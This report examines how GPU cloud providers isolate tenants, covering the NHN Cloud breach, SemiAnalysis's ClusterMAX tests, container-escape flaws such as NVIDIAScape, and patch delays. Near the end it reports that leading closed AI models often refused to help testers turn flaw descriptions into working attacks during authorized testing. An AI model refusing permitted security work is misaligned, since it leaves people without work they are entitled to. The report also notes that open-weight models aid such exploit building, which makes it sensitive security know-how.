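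The one confirmed case in December 2026 shows that attacks on GPU isolation also happen outside research. An attacker targeted a GPU data centre and got from a container there to systems that served other customers. A single confirmed case doesn't mean that such attacks are rare or new.

### A national provider with the usual driver

NHN Cloud offers a full range of cloud services, unlike small neoclouds that do little besides rent out GPUs. It is the largest operator in a South Korean government programme to build AI computing capacity. Digital Today reports that the company was responsible for more than 1 trillion won of the programme's 1.46 trillion won budget, and that its Seoul site has 7,656 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The breach is therefore not evidence that small providers are worse at security than large ones.

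The NHN Cloud breach matters to other providers because of the driver. Any provider, large or small, that puts several tenants' containers on one NVIDIA host exposes the same kind of kernel software to all of them. The way NHN arranged its hypervisors and management tools may be unique to NHN, and a neocloud with one tenant per machine and tightly limited credentials might have lost very little to the same flaw. But without the flaw's identifying number or the driver's version, other providers can't check whether their own machines are vulnerable. They can only install NVIDIA's latest driver and accept the interruption, without knowing whether the update fixes the flaw that the attackers used.

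## What is known about isolation at smaller GPU providers

A customer choosing a small GPU provider would want to know whether other customers' programs will run on the same machine and how quickly the provider installs NVIDIA's fixes. Some providers publish part of this information. Most of the independent evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, which rates GPU clouds under the name ClusterMAX.

### Whole servers, virtual machines and containers

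*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that CoreWeave rents out whole servers without a hypervisor and avoids putting several customers on one machine. A customer who escapes a container there gains control of a machine they already rent. Before a server passes to another customer, CoreWeave restarts it over the network from a clean copy of its software.

CoreWeave does not use a hypervisor, so it relies on other methods to separate its customers' networks. Every server has a programmable NVIDIA network card, called BlueField, that enforces the boundaries of the customer's private network. On the InfiniBand network, each customer gets its own partition key. CoreWeave also stops the server's operating system from reaching the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to control the server remotely. Some other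 neoclouds give customers direct access to the BMC. CoreWeave's restrictions also block many of the tools that engineers use to measure performance.

CoreWeave's earlier service, CoreWeave Classic, isolated customers much less strongly. It gave them separate sections of one shared Kubernetes cluster, and their containers could run on the same machines. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) describes how CoreWeave used vCluster's software to give each customer a control plane, then had a big team work for years on building its own Kubernetes service. A company with a few dozen engineers may not be able to do the same.

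According to Nanos and colleagues, Nebius and Crusoe run VMs on their GPU servers but don't split a server between customers. The VMs make it easier to isolate networks and to resize or copy disks. If one customer's VM fills the server, an attacker who compromised the hypervisor would find no other customer's VM there, but might be able to attack the provider's network from that machine.

Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) promises each Superclusters customer a dedicated cluster with no shared components inside the outer firewall. The customer has administrative control from the first day and can revoke Lambda's access. The promise covers only this product, so it doesn't show how customers who rent a single GPU from Lambda are isolated from each other.

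Runpod manages more than 20,000 GPUs and puts every user in a container, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *Runpod*. Runpod confirms that each rented "Pod" runs in its own container. Nanos and colleagues don't mention a VM around the container. If there isn't one, a customer who rents one GPU in an eight-GPU server could share a kernel with up to seven other customers.

Runpod's customers also don't learn who runs the machines they rent. They choose a region and either a "secure" or a "community" cloud. SemiAnalysis first tested a Runpod cluster on machines from FarmGPU, and Runpod later asked for a second test on another supplier's machines.

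Vast.ai is a marketplace for other companies' GPUs. Nanos, Nishball and Patel (*Vast.ai*) rented a machine in Czechia through it and were given a container. They looked up the machine's internet address to find out who owned the host, but could only narrow it down to two companies. Vast.ai gives each data centre an ID and offers a "secure cloud" filter, but it identifies the owner only by country. The company also says that many of the data centres hold ISO 27001, a certificate which shows that a company has a formal process for managing security but doesn't show whether a VM separates its customers.

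| Provider | What separates customers | Who supplies the machine | Network separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Separate servers | CoreWeave | BlueField cards and InfiniBand partition keys |
| Nebius | VMs (using KubeVirt) on servers it doesn't split | Nebius | Partly through the VM layer |
| Crusoe | VMs (using Cloud Hypervisor) on servers it doesn't split | Crusoe | Partly through the VM layer |
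| Lambda Superclusters | Separate clusters | Lambda | Nothing shared inside the outer firewall |
| Runpod | Containers | Suppliers that customers can't identify | No details in SemiAnalysis's review |
| Vast.ai | Mostly containers | Third parties, identified by country | No details in SemiAnalysis's review |

On a marketplace, each machine's owner has to install security fixes, and the customer may never have heard of that owner. Unless the marketplace forces updates, one careless owner can leave a machine vulnerable while the rest of the service is up to date. The owner also controls the host and can read a tenant's memory, so customers have to trust the owner as well as the other tenants.

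### Safe designs with unsafe settings

NVIDIA advises its cloud partners to put tenants in VMs and to give any tenant that can send commands to a cluster its own cluster. A provider that follows this advice still has to configure the network correctly, and several of the necessary settings are not the default.

On InfiniBand networks, a central program called the subnet manager hands out the partition keys. A customer with root on one server could send their own management messages to map the network or try to change the keys. A second type of key, the M_Key, makes devices reject such changes, and NVIDIA describes further keys for diagnostic tools and other functions. In the 2025 round, many providers gave Nanos and colleagues supposedly isolated clusters of two or four servers, from which they could see far more than their own 16 or 32 connections. They put much of the blame on NVIDIA's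 poor documentation, which has left few people in the industry with the right skills.

BlueField cards have a similar problem, because a customer with root on the server can get into the card unless the provider changes NVIDIA's default setting. Nanos and colleagues note that a "zero-trust" mode prevents this.

The provider whose vCluster installation SemiAnalysis broke into in 2026 had made the same kind of mistake. It gave tenants separate control planes but put them on shared machines. vCluster acknowledges that a separate control plane doesn't stop a container escape on a shared machine, and says providers often assume that software policies are enough to separate the workloads. vCluster has a product to sell, but it is also admitting the limits of its free version. Its option for separate machines, Private Nodes, became generally available in August 2025. The provider's software was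 more than two years out of date in 2026, so it probably didn't have that option.

### What the ClusterMAX ratings cover

SemiAnalysis reviewed 84 providers for *ClusterMAX 2.0* in November 2025 and gave 37 of them a medal, from Platinum to Bronze. By September 2026 it was tracking 323 providers. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 of these against a higher standard and awarded 19 medals.

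SemiAnalysis's medals are a poor guide to isolation, because it rates providers against one another in ten categories and security is only one of them. The others include price, storage and support. Runpod and Vast.ai both earned Bronze in the 2025 round despite relying on containers. In 2026 Nebius joined CoreWeave at Platinum and Lambda stayed at Silver. Crusoe fell from Gold to Bronze, which doesn't necessarily mean that its isolation got worse.

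In its 2025 review, SemiAnalysis asked whether an outside auditor had certified each provider, whether the InfiniBand or Ethernet network kept tenants apart, whether drivers and firmware were up to date, and how the provider would handle future flaws. Its staff then used the clusters as customers. By 2026 they were running full security audits and interviewing providers and their customers about parts of the design that a tenant can't see.

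In the 2026 tests, Nanos and colleagues found several ways to see information about other tenants besides the InfiniBand and monitoring faults. Tenants could reach some BMC networks, and providers hadn't divided some ordinary networks between customers. Some storage servers didn't enforce permissions properly, and some storage networks let customers reach an underlying layer that should have been hidden from them. On one cluster, the provider had a single key with root access to every server, so anyone who stole it would have had the same access.

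The providers knew in advance that SemiAnalysis would test them. It sent out its criteria on 6 August 2025, and Nanos and colleagues believe that many providers then delayed handing over a cluster while they built or changed services to meet the criteria. Some patched critical flaws they had just learned about from SemiAnalysis. The tested clusters may therefore have been in better condition than those of ordinary customers. Some could also have been in worse condition because the providers rushed, as happened with the provider that handed over a cluster before finishing its InfiniBand setup.

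SemiAnalysis's in-depth security tests of 2026 covered 25 providers, about 8% of those it tracks. All 25 had agreed to lend it a cluster, and a provider that knew its security was bad could have refused. ClusterMAX 3.0 ranks only managed clusters, so it excludes single GPUs and services that run models for customers, which are the products most likely to put strangers on the same machine.

### SemiAnalysis's commercial interests

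SemiAnalysis sells research on the companies it rates, including a financial model of AI clouds, and offers consulting on technical strategy and due diligence. Alarming findings help sell both. Providers also benefit from the ratings. CoreWeave, for example, promotes its top rating on a marketing page titled *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*.

Some of the companies that SemiAnalysis rates have also donated hardware for one of its benchmarks. The donors of more than $50 million of hardware included CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) introduced the ratings in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* and stated there that no payment from clients had any connection to a rating or comment.

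The ratings don't appear to simply favour donors. Microsoft's Azure fell from Gold to Silver in 2026, and SemiAnalysis criticized the shared machines of CoreWeave Classic in the publication that introduced the ratings. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a finding about visible InfiniBand connections, saying it could hurt the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test.

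A better reason for caution is that some of the praise can't have come from testing. For example, ClusterMAX 2.0 describes how CoreWeave scans its code and how its staff log in. A customer with a cluster for about five days can't verify those details, so they presumably came from CoreWeave. SemiAnalysis's reports of specific faults are more reliable because its staff saw the faults on machines they were using, and the providers generally fixed them.

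### Wiz's 35% and 37%

Wiz estimated that CVE-2024-0132 affected more than 35% of cloud environments and that NVIDIAScape affected 37% in 2025. Both estimates are about companies that use the cloud, not about GPU providers.

An environment is roughly one organization's collection of cloud accounts, so a drug company with one forgotten GPU machine could count as much as a neocloud with thousands of tenants. Wiz can examine only the environments it has access to, mainly those of its customers.

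Wiz published each figure when the flaw was new and nearly every installed copy of the toolkit was still vulnerable. The percentages therefore reflect how many organizations had the toolkit more than how many were slow to patch, and the small rise from 35% to 37% doesn't mean that patching got worse. Assessing neoclouds would require knowing what share of providers were still running a vulnerable version some weeks later, and whether those providers put several tenants on a host.

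### Amazon's notices and the versions found at smaller providers

Amazon's public notices give a good record of how one large cloud responded. AWS's *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2024-0133)* (2024), published five days after NVIDIA's disclosure, announced patched machine images for Amazon's two main container services and a new release of Bottlerocket, its version of Linux for running containers. One image's version number is dated 28 September, two days after the disclosure.

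The dates for the later flaws come from three AWS advisories for Amazon's general version of Linux: *ALASNVIDIA-2025-002* (2025), *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) and *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026).

| Flaw | NVIDIA's disclosure | Amazon's notice | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 26 September 2024 | 1 October 2024 | 5 |
| CVE-2025-23359 (the bypass) | 12 February 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 22 |
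| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | 15 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 2 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 1 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 19 |

The delay for the bypass was probably shorter than 22 days. The advisory refers customers to a release numbered 18 February, so the fixed package may have been available six days after the disclosure. For NVIDIAScape, Amazon issued its notice the same day Wiz published the complete attack.

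Updating an image doesn't fix machines that are already running, so AWS had to tell customers who manage their own hosts about the flaw and instruct them to replace those hosts, which stayed vulnerable until they did. A neocloud that runs the hosts itself can update them all without an announcement, so we can infer little about how quickly smaller providers patch from the number of public notices.

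In its 2025 tests on rented machines, SemiAnalysis built NVIDIAScape into containers based on standard AI images, and the escape worked at more than a dozen providers. Testing ended on 15 September 2025, two months after NVIDIA released the fix. Nanos and colleagues don't say how many providers they tried it on. If they tried all 84, at least 15% were vulnerable, and the proportion was higher if they tried fewer. They also don't say how many of the vulnerable machines held other customers' containers. The result is good evidence of slow patching, but it doesn't show that customers at a dozen companies could reach one another's data.

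One provider earned a Silver medal in that round, although SemiAnalysis found versions 1.16.2 and 1.17.4 of the toolkit on its machines. Version 1.16.2 is NVIDIA's incomplete patch from September 2024, and neither version has the fix for NVIDIAScape. The same provider had locked down simple command-line tools that had no known flaws, evidently accepting some inconvenience to customers for the sake of security, but had missed these far more important updates.

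Between April and July 2026, at least nine months after the fix for NVIDIAScape, Nanos and colleagues used it to escape containers at multiple providers and gain root on the VMs the containers ran in. They didn't try to break out of those VMs. The article gives no number to compare with the "over a dozen" of 2025, so it's unclear whether patching had improved.

Only a handful of the neoclouds had an automated system for following security bulletins, and most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer, which explains some of the delay in patching. One provider that SemiAnalysis rated Bronze failed all four of its published version checks, for CUDA, runc, Docker and network card firmware. The provider's version of Docker had a flaw that could let a malicious container run code as root on the host. Updating NVIDIA's toolkit would not have fixed this flaw, because it is a separate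 way to escape a container.

A monthly patching cycle is especially risky now that AI models can help turn the public description of a flaw into a working attack. The leading closed models often refused to help SemiAnalysis's staff do this, so they did much of the work with open-weight models, which criminals can also use.

### Who gets advance warning

NVIDIA runs an embargo programme, in which it tells some providers about flaws before disclosing them publicly, on condition that they keep the details secret until then. In 2025 Nanos and colleagues wrote that "top-tier providers" belonged to the programme and received notice of flaws like NVIDIAScape, but didn't name the providers. CoreWeave advertises its "robust embargo programs" without naming the suppliers. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis was still urging neoclouds to join NVIDIA's programme, so some presumably hadn't. AMD set up its own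 programme after SemiAnalysis and several providers asked for one.

With advance warning of NVIDIAScape, a provider could have prepared and tested the update beforehand and installed it on the day of disclosure. Other providers had two days after disclosure before Wiz published the attack, and one that had just finished its monthly updates might have remained exposed for another four weeks. Amazon's quick response in July 2025 might equally reflect advance warning or a well-staffed security team.

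A provider could also learn of a flaw when researchers tested its systems. Wiz's toolkit escape succeeded at Replicate and DigitalOcean, and Wiz then worked with both companies on fixes, so they probably learned of the first flaw before the public did. Smaller companies that Wiz didn't test did not get this early warning.

An embargo gives a provider time to prepare a patch before a flaw is disclosed. Even if a few attackers already know of the flaw, the patch protects the provider from the many more who learn of it on the day of disclosure. Nanos and colleagues report that some security staff nevertheless think embargoes are losing their value. They argue that if an AI model finds a flaw for one researcher, it has probably found the same flaw for others, so keeping it on a private list achieves little. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, has made the same argument. It applies well to the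 toolkit because the toolkit's source code is public.

### Are smaller providers weaker?

The case against smaller providers rests mostly on slow patching and poor configuration. Prompt patching and good configuration take skilled staff, and SemiAnalysis found that many companies did not have enough. Outside researchers also have less reason to look for flaws at smaller providers. Microsoft and Google pay more than $100,000 for reports of the most serious flaws in their clouds, while Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for reports. The others offer at most a contact address. A small provider may therefore have a clean public record simply because nobody has tested it.

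Large companies have failed too. Researchers reached other tenants' credentials on Azure, and the breach at NHN Cloud involved a national data centre. In the 2026 tests, Azure passed the checks for runc and NVIDIA's toolkit, but its GPU driver was older than the recommended minimum. Cloudflare put each customer's container in a separate VM and still exposed leftover data on its disks. It published a detailed account of the flaw, but most of the failing neoclouds in SemiAnalysis's article remain anonymous, so their customers can't find out whether their provider was one of them.

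A small provider that rents out whole servers may also expose fewer people than a large service that shares them. If the small provider installs a toolkit fix two months late but never puts two tenants on a machine, an escape during those months gives an attacker only their own server, provided that the network and the credentials on the server are properly restricted. A large service that patches within two days but puts eight tenants on each host exposes seven neighbours during those two days, and again whenever an attacker has a flaw NVIDIA doesn't know about.

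How a provider separates tenants matters more than its size, and a single company may use several methods. Leading AI laboratories rent enough machines to set terms, and they generally insist on whole servers and let the provider's staff read information about the system but not change it. Someone who rents one GPU by the hour from the same provider may get a container on a shared host, so a list of famous customers is weak evidence of the isolation a small customer will get.
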